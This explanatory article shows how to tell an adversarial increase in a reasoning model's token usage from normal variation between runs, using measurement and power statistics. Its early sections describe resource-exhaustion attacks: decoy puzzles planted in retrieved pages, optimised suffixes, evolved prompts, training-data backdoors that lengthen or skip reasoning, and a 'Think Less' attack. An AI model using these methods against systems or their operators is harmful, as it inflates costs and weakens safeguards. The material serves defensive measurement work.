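# Telling an adversarial increase in reasoning length from normal variation between runs

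## Reasoning length and the attacks that try to change it

A reasoning model is a large language model that generates intermediate working before it gives its answer. Given an arithmetic puzzle, it may try one approach, check the result, go back to correct an error, and only then write the two lines that the user reads. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. The tokens in the working are reasoning tokens. Reasoning length is the number of reasoning tokens in one run, meaning one execution of one prompt on one model under stated settings. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

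Some attackers try to make a model generate far more reasoning tokens than the task needs, so that somebody pays more or waits longer. It is hard to show that such an attack works because the length of a model's reasoning varies between runs of the same prompt. A long chain of reasoning after an attack may result from the attack, or it may be one of the longer chains that the unchanged prompt sometimes produces.

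Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, at the same rate as the answer. In a worked example on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens for a 300-token answer and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens. Reasoning also delays the answer, because the model generates tokens one after another and the answer comes last. Google warns that its Gemini models may take significantly longer to reach the first token of the answer at the high thinking setting. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVERTHINK* that chatbots and assistants are usually free or sold at a flat price, so the company that runs the application pays for the extra tokens, while other users may wait behind the long request.

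Long reasoning alone does not indicate an attack. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models may generate long, repetitive chains for a sum as simple as 2+3, a tendency researchers call overthinking.

### What an experimenter can observe

How much of the reasoning an experimenter can see depends on who runs the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the full trace is available, and hosting companies such as Together AI return it in a separate field. The large commercial providers withhold it. OpenAI returns a summary on request, along with an exact count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that a separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and that many recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The customer pays for the full reasoning either way, so the length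 of the visible summary is no guide to the length of the reasoning. The provider's own token count is the figure to use. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* documents this count for Claude, and Google supplies one for Gemini.

A token count is enough to measure reasoning length, but an experimenter who has only the count cannot tell whether the model used the extra tokens to work through a planted puzzle or to check the user's question a second time. The count can also be missing or zero, since Claude may skip reasoning for a simple query at lower effort settings.

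### Temperature, greedy decoding and the token cap

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Under sampling, it picks at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how even the probabilities are. If token *i* has the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, sampling at temperature *T* picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.69 and 0.31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same chain on every run. Under sampling, a single draw can change the chain's length considerably. If the word "wait" comes up where the model might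 have written its conclusion, another round of checking may follow.

Experimenters cannot choose greedy decoding on many commercial models, though it seems the obvious way to remove variation between runs. Anthropic's interface rejects any non-default temperature on its recent models, and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Deployed systems usually use the default settings anyway, so experimenters who want to know an attack's effect on them have to measure the variation and allow for it. Many providers also offer an effort setting, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance that changes how much the model tends to reason without fixing a number of tokens. Reasoning lengths are comparable only between runs that use the same effort setting.

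The token cap, by contrast, is a strict limit on how many tokens a run may generate. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply it to the reasoning and the answer together. A run that reaches the cap stops, sometimes before the answer has begun, and the customer still pays for the tokens. Such a run is an incomplete observation of length. If reasoning uses all 16,000 tokens allowed under a cap, its uncapped length is unknown but would have been at least 16,000 tokens.

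### How attackers change the length

Attacks that raise a model's running costs are older than reasoning models. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites the 2021 "sponge examples" of Shumailov and colleagues, which are inputs that make a model use more energy and respond more slowly. Attackers have targeted reasoning models through retrieved text, the prompt itself and the training data.

Many applications fetch web pages or documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. Kumar and colleagues place a decoy problem, such as a Sudoku, in such a page. The model spends tokens on the decoy, then answers the original question correctly, so the user notices nothing. A decoy's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how much reasoning it causes. On three models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, Sudokus took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 8,923 for problems from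 the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that long tasks with many small, checkable steps cause the most backtracking. *CODE* (2026) also uses retrieved material, but prolongs the reasoning through contradictions in poisoned documents.

An automated search produces optimised suffixes by varying a string of tokens attached to the prompt, scoring each version by how much reasoning it causes or is expected to cause, and keeping the better ones. *RECUR* (2026) reviews several such methods. Some use the model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters, while others need only its responses. A related method in *Inducing Overthink* (2026) evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, scoring them on a combination of the response's length in tokens and its verbal markers of overthinking. Prompts evolved on a small open model also lengthened the output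 of large commercial models.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data that tie a trigger, such as a particular phrase, to a particular behaviour. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors whose trigger makes the model write an excessively long chain of reasoning, and others whose trigger makes it skip the reasoning and answer at once. Backdoors complicate the choice of comparison, because an experimenter can compare the triggered runs with runs of the same model without the trigger or with runs of a model trained on clean data, and the two comparisons may give different results.

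An attacker may want a model to reason less, as the reasoning-skipping backdoor shows. The best-known evidence that this can help an attack comes from OpenAI. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and measured how often attacks on the answer succeeded. Where the correct behaviour was unambiguous, as in arithmetic with a planted instruction to answer 42, the success rate mostly fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The paper found little such benefit for misuse requests, where the policy left room for interpretation. Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

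If reasoning protects a model, an attacker gains by cutting it short. The "Think Less" attack in the same paper combines a prompt for shortening reasoning, found by human testers, with 64 examples of the unwanted behaviour. It shortened o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's, and o1-mini was also more vulnerable. Zaremba and colleagues note that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. The monitor would need a record of how short reasoning gets in ordinary runs.

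They also describe the opposite failure, "nerd sniping", in which the model reasons far longer than is typical for a task of that difficulty, apparently in unproductive loops. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of cases than at the median length. This does not establish that length caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could produce both. Very long chains also occurred even though the attackers in these tests mostly wanted a wrong answer and did not need long reasoning, so a very long chain alone does not show that an attacker was trying to lengthen it.

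### One clean run and one attacked run

The usual measure of such an attack is the length ratio, which is mean reasoning length under attack divided by mean reasoning length on the clean prompt (the original prompt with nothing added or changed). A ratio of 1 means no change, 2 means the length doubled, and 0.5 means it halved. Because attacks can lengthen or shorten reasoning, the natural logarithm of the ratio is often more convenient, with a doubling at +0.69, a halving at −0.69 and no change at zero. It helps to check which quantity is the numerator, since Zaremba and colleagues plot compute without the attack divided by compute with it.

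Kumar and colleagues report length ratios as high as 46, and chance is an unlikely explanation for an increase of that size. Chance is harder to rule out when the increase is smaller. For example, an experimenter might run a clean prompt once and get 800 reasoning tokens, then add the attack, run it once more and get 1,100. The length ratio is 1.375, an increase of more than a third, but one run of each prompt isn't enough to show that the attack caused it.

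Now suppose the experimenter runs the clean prompt ten times and gets 560, 640, 710, 800, 850, 930, 1,010, 1,100, 1,340 and 2,060 tokens. The list includes both numbers from the original pair, so the unchanged prompt can give 800 tokens in one run and 1,100 in another. The experimenter could not have learned this from the original pair alone.

The mean of the ten runs is 1,000 tokens. The **standard deviation** describes how far single runs typically lie from that mean. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root, which gives 438 tokens here. With a single run the formula divides by zero, so one run per side gives no estimate of the spread. The **coefficient of variation**, or CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 0.44. It can be used to compare prompts that need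 very different amounts of reasoning. The longest run strongly affects both figures, and without it the mean would drop from 1,000 to 882.

The **standard error** estimates how much the mean of ten runs, rather than the length of a single run, would vary if the experimenter repeated the whole set of ten. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 438/√10, or about 138 tokens. Halving it takes four times as many runs. The experimenter can use the standard error to calculate a **confidence interval**, a range of plausible values for the true mean. A 95% interval for ten runs extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, here from about 690 to 1,310 tokens. Over many repeated studies, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true mean, provided that the lengths are not too lopsided for so small a sample.

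A **p-value** is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the attack does nothing. The ten clean runs give a rough estimate of it for the original pair. They form 90 ordered pairs, and in 26 of these the second run is at least 1.375 times as long as the first, so noise alone would produce an increase this large in about 29% of comparisons. The figure is 58% if a decrease by the same factor would also have counted as a finding. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and both estimates are far above that. The 29% is not the probability that the attack does nothing, because the calculation assumes that it does nothing.

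A non-significant p-value would not show that the attack fails, because the study may have low **power**, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose the attack multiplies reasoning length by 1.375, and attacked runs vary as much, in proportion, as clean ones. With ten runs on each side, a standard test on the logarithms of the lengths would reach significance only about four times in ten. If the CV were 0.1 instead of 0.44, the same number of runs would detect the effect almost every time.

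## How much reasoning length varies when nothing is changed

The ten run lengths in the example above are made up. In published measurements on real models, the spread over repeated runs of one prompt ranges from under a fifth of the typical length to more than the typical length itself, so no single allowance for noise suits every experiment. The spread comes from the random choice of tokens, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and changes a provider makes to its service.

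### The random choice of tokens

A run has no preset length. The reasoning normally ends when the model produces a special closing marker, and because the output is sampled, that marker may appear early or late.

If the marker had the same probability *p* at every step, lengths would follow the geometric distribution, which also describes the number of die rolls needed to get a six. The mean is 1/*p* and the standard deviation is √(1−*p*)/*p*. For small *p* the two are almost equal, so the CV is close to 1. If *p* were 0.001, the mean would be 1,000 tokens, but one run in ten would end within about 105 tokens and another one in ten would exceed 2,300.

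Lengths vary less than this when a task has a fixed series of steps, because the model is unlikely to stop before the last step. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof about overthinking in which a problem needs *K* successful moves and each attempt at a move succeeds with probability *p*. If a run stopped at its *K*th success, its length would have a CV of √((1−*p*)/*K*), or 0.22 for ten moves with *p* = 0.5.

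Lengths are less regular on other tasks. One run may factor an equation while another tries out numbers, and every later token builds on that early choice. The lengths for a single question then vary both between methods and within each one.

### Rounding errors under greedy decoding

Repeated runs often differ even under greedy decoding, because computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that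 also rounds to 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same answer in either order.

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). A different order shifts the token probabilities slightly. The most likely token usually stays the same, but a small shift can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first. In one pair of runs from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the second, and the two texts differed from that word on.

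To measure the effect on length, Yuan and colleagues ran each question under 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They used greedy decoding and capped output at 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the output length (reasoning and answer together) over the 12 runs, then averaged over questions. AIME'24 is a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition, MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

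| Model | Number format | AIME'24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | BF16 | 9,190 | 2,774 | 5,508 |
| | FP16 | 5,990 | 2,090 | 4,283 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 139 | 263 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | BF16 | 9,349 | 4,015 | 4,733 |
| | FP16 | 7,822 | 2,518 | 3,652 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 146 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | BF16 | 211 | 53 | 8 |
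| | FP16 | 48 | 15 | 1 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Average standard deviation of output length, in tokens, over 12 configurations*

The paper's abstract understates the largest effect by calling it a difference of 9,000 tokens in response length, because that figure is an average standard deviation. Among any 12 numbers, the gap between the largest and the smallest is at least 1.9 times the standard deviation. The average gap between the longest and shortest runs of a question on AIME'24 was therefore at least 17,600 tokens for the Qwen-based model. No run could exceed 32,768 tokens, so no question's mean could either, and the average CV was therefore at least 0.28. It was probably a good deal higher, because few questions are likely to have had a mean near the cap.

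These gaps start with tiny differences in token probabilities. Before the texts diverged, the probability of the leading token typically varied by less than half a percentage point between configurations. In BF16, that was enough to make the Qwen-based model's texts diverge on every AIME'24 problem, after 46 tokens on average, and on 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, after 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the texts diverged on only a few per cent of the MATH500 problems (5.8% according to the paper's table, 2.2% according to its main text), typically after more than 1,800 tokens.

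Each of the 12 runs used a different configuration, so the table shows how reasoning length varies when hardware or batching changes. Repeating a run on one machine with the same configuration may produce much less variation. Greedy decoding can also make a small model get stuck repeating itself, which would make some runs reach the cap and widen the spread beyond what sampling gives. The result still matters for attack experiments, because an attacked prompt is often longer than the clean one and an experimenter short of memory might process it in smaller batches. Nothing suggests that smaller batches tend to lengthen reasoning, but the change could add or remove thousands of tokens on a single question.

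An experimenter with an open-weight model can largely remove this source of variation by calculating in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues also offer LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, and uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the examples diverged.

Even perfectly repeatable lengths don't show whether an attack works. If a clean prompt gives exactly 800 tokens every time and the attacked prompt exactly 1,100, that is still only one reasoning path per prompt. Any change to the prompt, even a harmless rewording, can make the model pick a different token where two were nearly tied and so follow a different path. The extra 300 tokens may therefore have nothing to do with the attack.

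With sampling on, both rounding and random draws make runs differ, and it is less clear how much rounding adds. Yuan and colleagues tested this for accuracy rather than length. Lower precision usually went with more variation between configurations, but on AIME'24, with 64 runs per problem, the Qwen-based model's accuracy varied more in FP32 (0.74 percentage points) than in BF16 (0.37). Random draws already send runs down different paths, so the small shifts in probability that rounding causes may change the overall distribution of lengths very little.

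The choice of software can also change the output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the component that calculates how each token relates to the earlier ones, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Two nominally identical set-ups can therefore easily produce different text, though not necessarily text of a different length.

### Changes at the provider

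Customers of a commercial model don't choose the hardware or the batch size, and they often can't fix the random draws either. Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) note in *ReasonBENCH* that most of the providers they used, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, don't let users set a seed, the number that would make the software repeat the same draws. Even with a seed, the output can change when the provider's infrastructure changes.

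A provider may also change what it runs under the same model name. Verma lists several changes that can affect results: a revised tokenizer, a new chat template (the fixed text that wraps the user's message), a compressed version of the model, a newer engine, or a different default for the thinking mode. Such a change can shift every run in the same direction, whereas random draws lengthen some runs and shorten others. If an experimenter collects the clean runs on Monday and the attacked runs on Friday, and the provider raises the default amount of reasoning on Wednesday, the length ratio will include that change, and extra runs on Friday will not average it out. Alternating clean and attacked runs within one session avoids most of this problem.

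Potamitis and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how often whole sessions drift. They ran each set-up 30 times and divided the variation in scores among its possible sources. For the models they compared, differences between whole repetitions accounted for only 0.6% of the variance. Most of the randomness in the scores therefore came from individual questions rather than from repetitions that were good or bad overall. The 0.6% figure is for scores rather than reasoning length, and it doesn't rule out a sudden change after an update.

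### A hundred runs of each prompt

The largest set of repeated runs comes from *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), which generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The coefficient of variation of output length averaged 1.09 across prompts and exceeded 1 for 78.6% of them. On average, the 90th percentile was 4.6 times the median and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. At those ratios, a prompt with a median response of 300 tokens would produce a response longer than about 1,400 tokens one time in ten, and longer than about 3,200 tokens one time in a hundred.

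This is a **heavy tail**, meaning that very long runs are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The researchers also tested how well standard distributions fit the lengths. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lengths follow a normal curve, fit adequately for 60.3% of prompts. The exponential distribution, the continuous version of the constant stopping probability described above, did so for only 10.7%. The log-t distribution did best, at 93.1%. In it, the logarithms follow Student's *t*, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but puts more probability on extreme values.

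These percentages come from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a fitted curve and the data. A pass means only that 100 runs gave no clear evidence against the curve. The test is also lenient here because each curve was tested on the same data it was fitted to, so the 93.1% for the log-t distribution may be too high. The log-normal result is more informative, since even this lenient test rejected that curve for nearly 40% of prompts. Taking logarithms makes the lengths less skewed, but many prompts still have extreme runs on the logarithmic scale.

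### Why some runs go on so long

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* also gives a theoretical argument for the heavy tail. It treats each run as having a fixed probability *p* of stopping at each token, where *p* varies between runs. A run then lasts beyond *n* tokens with probability (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup> for small *p* and shrinks very fast as *n* grows. But over many runs, the chance of exceeding *n* tokens is the average of e<sup>−*pn*</sup> over all the values of *p*, and for large *n* only the runs with a very small *p* contribute to it.

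The argument then assumes that near zero the density of *p* is roughly *c p*<sup>α−1</sup>, where *c* and α are positive constants. Averaging gives

P(*L* > *n*) ≈ ∫ *c p*<sup>α−1</sup> e<sup>−*pn*</sup> d*p* = *c* Γ(α) / *n*<sup>α</sup>,

where *L* is the length of a run and Γ(α), the gamma function, is just a number once α is known. The result is a power law. Under a power law with α = 2, doubling the length divides the probability by four, so if 1% of runs exceed 5,000 tokens, 0.25% exceed 10,000. With one stopping probability for all runs, doubling the length squares the probability, and the 1% becomes 0.01%.

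Very long runs become much more common when the stopping probability varies between runs, even with only two kinds of run and the same mean length. If every run has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each token, the mean is 500 tokens and about 1 run in 22,000 exceeds 5,000. If instead 90% of runs have a 1 in 250 chance and 10% have a 1 in 2,750 chance, the mean is still 500 tokens, but about 1 run in 60 exceeds 5,000 and the coefficient of variation (CV) rises from 1 to about 2.3.

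The power law depends on the assumption about very small values of *p*, which is plausible but which the researchers did not measure directly. If the stopping probability never fell below some floor, the tail would eventually shrink exponentially. The stopping probability also does not stay constant within a run. In the paper's example, a model writing structured data is very unlikely to stop before the closing bracket. The theorem and the fitted curve differ in the far tail, since a log-t distribution falls off more slowly than any power law. A hundred runs per prompt are too few to distinguish them, and the token cap cuts off the region where they differ most.

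The argument suggests that a reasoning model is likely to end its reasoning soon after it settles on an answer, and that long runs occur when it keeps rechecking the same step, because the probability of ending then stays low at every token. The unproductive loops that Zaremba and colleagues call nerd sniping fit this description, and training may do little to discourage them. Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their model of reasoning, a reward that depends only on a correct final answer never favours stopping at a finite average length, because one more attempt can only help. Real training has length limits and sometimes penalties for long reasoning, so the theorem explains a tendency toward long reasoning but gives no estimate of its size.

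### Why another study found much less variation

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, also generated 16 responses to each prompt, using Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The prompts covered school mathematics, short programming tasks, long texts and chat. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the average distance of the response lengths from their median, as a percentage of that median. For each pairing of model and prompt type, they reported the figure for the median prompt, which ranged from 11.5% (mathematics on Qwen) to 18.2% (long texts on Llama).

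Part of the contrast with a CV of 1.09 comes from the choice of measure, because an average distance from the median gives less weight to extreme runs than a standard deviation does. The ten made-up runs above have a CV of 0.44 but a spread of 32% on the measure that Wang and colleagues used. If lengths were normally distributed, 11.5% and 18.2% would correspond to CVs of about 0.14 and 0.23. A heavy tail would make the CVs higher, and these models do show one. In six examples that the researchers picked out, the longest repeated run was 2.0 to 4.0 times the median.

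The difference in measures cannot explain the whole gap. The two measures agree for an exponential distribution, which has a CV of 1 and an average distance from the median of 100% of the median. One study averaged over prompts while the other took the middle prompt, but this does not explain the gap either, since more than three quarters of the 1,000 chat prompts had a CV above 1. A sample of sixteen runs will usually not include the one response in a hundred that is ten times the typical length. But the chat responses varied widely even without such rare cases, with an average 90th percentile of 4.6 times the median.

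The lengths themselves must therefore have behaved differently. The task may be one reason, because a school mathematics problem has a definite solution to write out, whereas a casual chat request can get a sentence or an essay. But the task cannot explain all of the difference, since the chat prompts in the 16-run study also stayed within the 11.5 to 18.2% range. The model, the temperature and the token cap may each have contributed. A cap can even eliminate the variation. When Verma ran the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a cap of 256 tokens, every run reached the cap before giving an answer, so the measured reasoning length was always 256 tokens.

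The same mechanism applies to reasoning models, which also stop when a particular marker comes up and can also take a short path or a long one. The percentages do not apply, because both studies counted whole responses rather than reasoning, and because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for detours. In the 12-configuration experiment, lengths on AIME'24 in BF16 varied by thousands of tokens for the reasoning models and by a couple of hundred for the others. Using the 15% from one study or the 109% from the other could therefore give an estimate that is wrong by a large factor. Ten or twenty runs of the clean prompt would give a better figure for the model being tested.

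### Steady scores with unsteady costs

*ReasonBENCH* covers more recent models and 30 runs of each set-up. Potamitis and colleagues tested 12 reasoning models on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnets. They also tested ten prompting strategies on a separate model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Some of these strategies call the model many times to search for an answer. They recorded the quality and cost of the answers. When the model, price and prompt are fixed, cost can change between runs only through the number of output tokens, so the cost figures, unlike the quality scores, reflect variation in length.

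The study ran three strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Its best-known result is that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. This supports the earlier finding that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs, here through a commercial interface. The result does not measure reasoning length, and GPT-4.1 Nano is not a reasoning model. Some of the strategies also make random choices, which could explain part of the spread. The researchers suggest batching and other infrastructure effects as further causes, but did not test them.

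A model can have steady scores but unsteady costs, or the reverse. Potamitis and colleagues measure variation between runs with an index that compares it with the overall spread on each task. Of the 12 models, Qwen3-235B had the least steady scores, at 3.94, but the steadiness of its costs was about average, at 0.84. GPT-5.4 mini had the third steadiest scores, at 0.89, but the second least steady costs, at 1.20. Consistent answers are therefore no evidence of consistent reasoning length. The index is useful for ranking models, but it can't be converted into a CV because it depends on the spread of the whole group.

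### Variation within a question and between questions

Some published figures on length mix two kinds of variation. One is the run-to-run variation on a single question. The other is the difference between questions, since a hard problem needs more reasoning than an easy one. When an experimenter pools runs from many questions, the total variance is the sum of the two:

Var(*L*) = average of the variances within questions + variance of the question means.

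Suppose an easy question takes 500 tokens on average and a hard one 10,000, each with a CV of 0.4. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both gives a mean of 5,250 tokens and a standard deviation of about 5,530, for a CV of 1.05. That is almost the same as the average CV for the 1,000 chat prompts, but the researchers calculated a CV for each of those prompts separately, so their average doesn't include differences between prompts.

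A good attack experiment runs the same questions with and without the attack, so each question serves as its own comparison and the large differences between questions cancel out. The variation between runs of the same question remains, and a figure pooled across questions can greatly overstate it.

Zhai and colleagues ran 150 problems from MATH-500, the set used in the earlier experiment, three times each on four reasoning models at a temperature of 0.7. They then pooled each model's 450 outputs and sorted them by length. The longest tenth averaged 32 times the length of the shortest tenth for DeepSeek-R1, and 13 times for QwQ-32B, another open-weight model. (The ratios are safer to use than the lengths, which the paper gives in words, because its longest group averages 8,898 words, more than its cap of 8,192 tokens should allow.) Much of this range presumably reflects the problems, which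 run from easy to very hard. The researchers compared the three runs of each problem for redundancy, the share of the reasoning that came after the model could already answer correctly. This doesn't show how much the length varied between runs, because the share can stay at 80% while the length doubles.

*ReasonBENCH* has the same limitation on commercial models, where it would otherwise be most useful. GPT-5 mini averaged 1,650 output tokens, with an average deviation from a task's mean of 88%. The corresponding figures were 1,442 tokens and 126% for GPT-5.4 mini, 387 and 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 6,475 and 60% for Gemini 3 Flash. These percentages probably describe single answers to different questions rather than variation between whole runs, so they would include differences in difficulty. The 95% interval for the GPT-5 mini average extends only about 2% on either side, and 30 runs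 of each task could not have produced such a narrow interval if the averages of whole runs had differed by anything like 88%. Potamitis and colleagues leave the variation within single problems to future work.

For reasoning models, the 12-configuration experiment gives the cleaner evidence, because Yuan and colleagues calculated the spread for each question before averaging. The spread in tokens also depended heavily on the task. In BF16, the Qwen-based model's average standard deviation was more than three times as large on AIME'24 as on MATH500. An experimenter who measures the noise in tokens on easy questions and applies it to hard ones would therefore expect far too little variation. The same per-question calculation works on a commercial model if the experimenter runs each clean prompt repeatedly and stores the provider's reasoning-token count for every run by question.

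## How small an increase this variation can hide

The more a prompt's reasoning length varies between clean runs, the more runs an experimenter needs to detect an attack. With moderate variation, about ten runs of each prompt are enough to detect a doubling in length, but detecting a 5% increase takes more than 1,600. A provider monitoring live traffic may need millions of requests, because attacked requests are mixed with ordinary ones.

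The calculations below assume log-normal lengths, where *s* is the standard deviation of log length over repeated runs of one question. Unless stated otherwise, *s* is 0.5, which gives a CV of about 0.53. This is an illustrative value, well inside the range of published measurements. The calculations also assume that the attack multiplies the length of every run by the same factor *r*, which leaves *s* unchanged. The length ratio is then *r* whether the experimenter compares means or medians.

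### Two single runs

For two runs of the same clean prompt, the difference between the logarithms of their lengths has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*√2, or 0.707. The second run is more than 1.5 times as long as the first if the difference exceeds ln 1.5 = 0.405, or 0.57 standard deviations, which happens about 28% of the time. It is more than twice as long about 16% of the time and more than three times as long about 6% of the time. An experimenter who runs each prompt once would therefore see reasoning length at least double in about one comparison in six, even if the attack did nothing.

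### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the experimenter runs the clean prompt *n* times and the attacked prompt *n* times, averages the logarithms for each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has a variance of *s*²/*n*, so the difference has a variance of 2*s*²/*n* and a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. To reach significance 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The smallest effect that the study detects with 80% power is therefore

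ln *r* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*√(2/*n*),

and solving for the number of runs gives

*n* = 15.7 *s*² / (ln *r*)².

| Length ratio *r* | *s* = 0.2 (CV 0.20) | *s* = 0.5 (CV 0.53) | *s* = 0.9 (CV 1.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 24 | 78 |
| 1.2 | 19 | 119 | 383 |
| 1.1 | 70 | 432 | 1,400 |
| 1.05 | 264 | 1,649 | 5,342 |

*Approximate runs needed on each side for 80% power at the 5% level*

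Halving the log ratio quadruples the number of runs needed, so the numbers rise quickly in the last rows. The smallest entries are slightly too low because the formula treats *s* as known. An experimenter who estimates *s* from the same runs needs one or two more runs in each group. A one-sided test, which looks only for longer reasoning, needs about a fifth fewer runs but cannot detect an attack that shortens reasoning.

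The same formula gives the smallest ratio that a fixed number of runs can reliably detect. With *s* = 0.5, that ratio is about 1.9 for ten runs on each side, 1.44 for 30 and 1.22 for 100. The ten made-up clean runs in the first section have an *s* of 0.38, so detecting the ratio of 1.375 in that example would take about 23 runs on each side.

A study that is too small can also exaggerate an effect. If an attack lengthens reasoning by 20% and the experimenter makes ten runs with the attack and ten without, the result is significant only about one time in eight. To be significant, the measured increase must be roughly 55% or more, nearly three times the true figure. In a null comparison, where both sets of ten runs come from the same clean prompt, noise alone makes the typical lengths differ by a factor of 1.55 or more about one time in twenty.

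Potamitis and colleagues used a similar calculation, for scores rather than lengths, to plan the 30 runs of each set-up in *ReasonBENCH*. They wanted 90% power to detect a difference of five percentage points between two set-ups, which they calculated would require a standard deviation between runs of no more than about 2.1 points. They also found that nine runs would be enough to show that a set-up with a standard deviation of 4 points exceeds this limit. But detecting the five-point difference at that standard deviation would take about 15 runs.

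*ReasonBENCH* illustrates how slowly precision improves with more runs. Across the models compared, the median width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 5 points with three runs to 3.19 with ten and 1.85 with 30. From the ten-run width, the square-root rule predicts 1.84 for 30 runs. Each *ReasonBENCH* score averages over at least 50 questions, which cancels much of the noise, so 30 runs are less informative about reasoning length on a single question. With *s* = 0.5, 30 runs on each side would detect a 20% increase in length only about three times in ten.

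### Wide spreads and heavy tails

The required number of runs is proportional to *s*², so a poor guess at the spread can make the planned number badly wrong. At the spreads Wang and colleagues measured on two non-reasoning models, detecting a 20% increase would take roughly 10 to 25 runs on each side. At the average CV of the 1,000 chat prompts in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, it would take about 370.

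A small pilot study still leaves this range wide. If ten clean runs give an estimate of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for *s* extends from about 0.34 to 0.91, and detecting a 20% increase could take anywhere from 56 to 394 runs. Thirty pilot runs would narrow the required number to between about 75 and 213. An experimenter with several similar questions can get a steadier figure by estimating *s* on each and averaging the variances.

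All of these numbers are too low if the lengths have a heavier tail than a log-normal distribution, as they did for many of the chat prompts. The study of those prompts mostly used a log-t distribution with its tail parameter fixed at 3.5, which fit 90.6% of them. If the middle half of runs covered the same range of lengths for a log-normal prompt and a log-t prompt, the two would look much alike in a small sample. But the logarithms of the log-t lengths would have about 1.9 times the variance, so detecting a 20% increase by comparing average logarithms would take about 220 runs on each side instead of 119. A test that gives less weight to extreme runs can reduce the number of extra runs needed.

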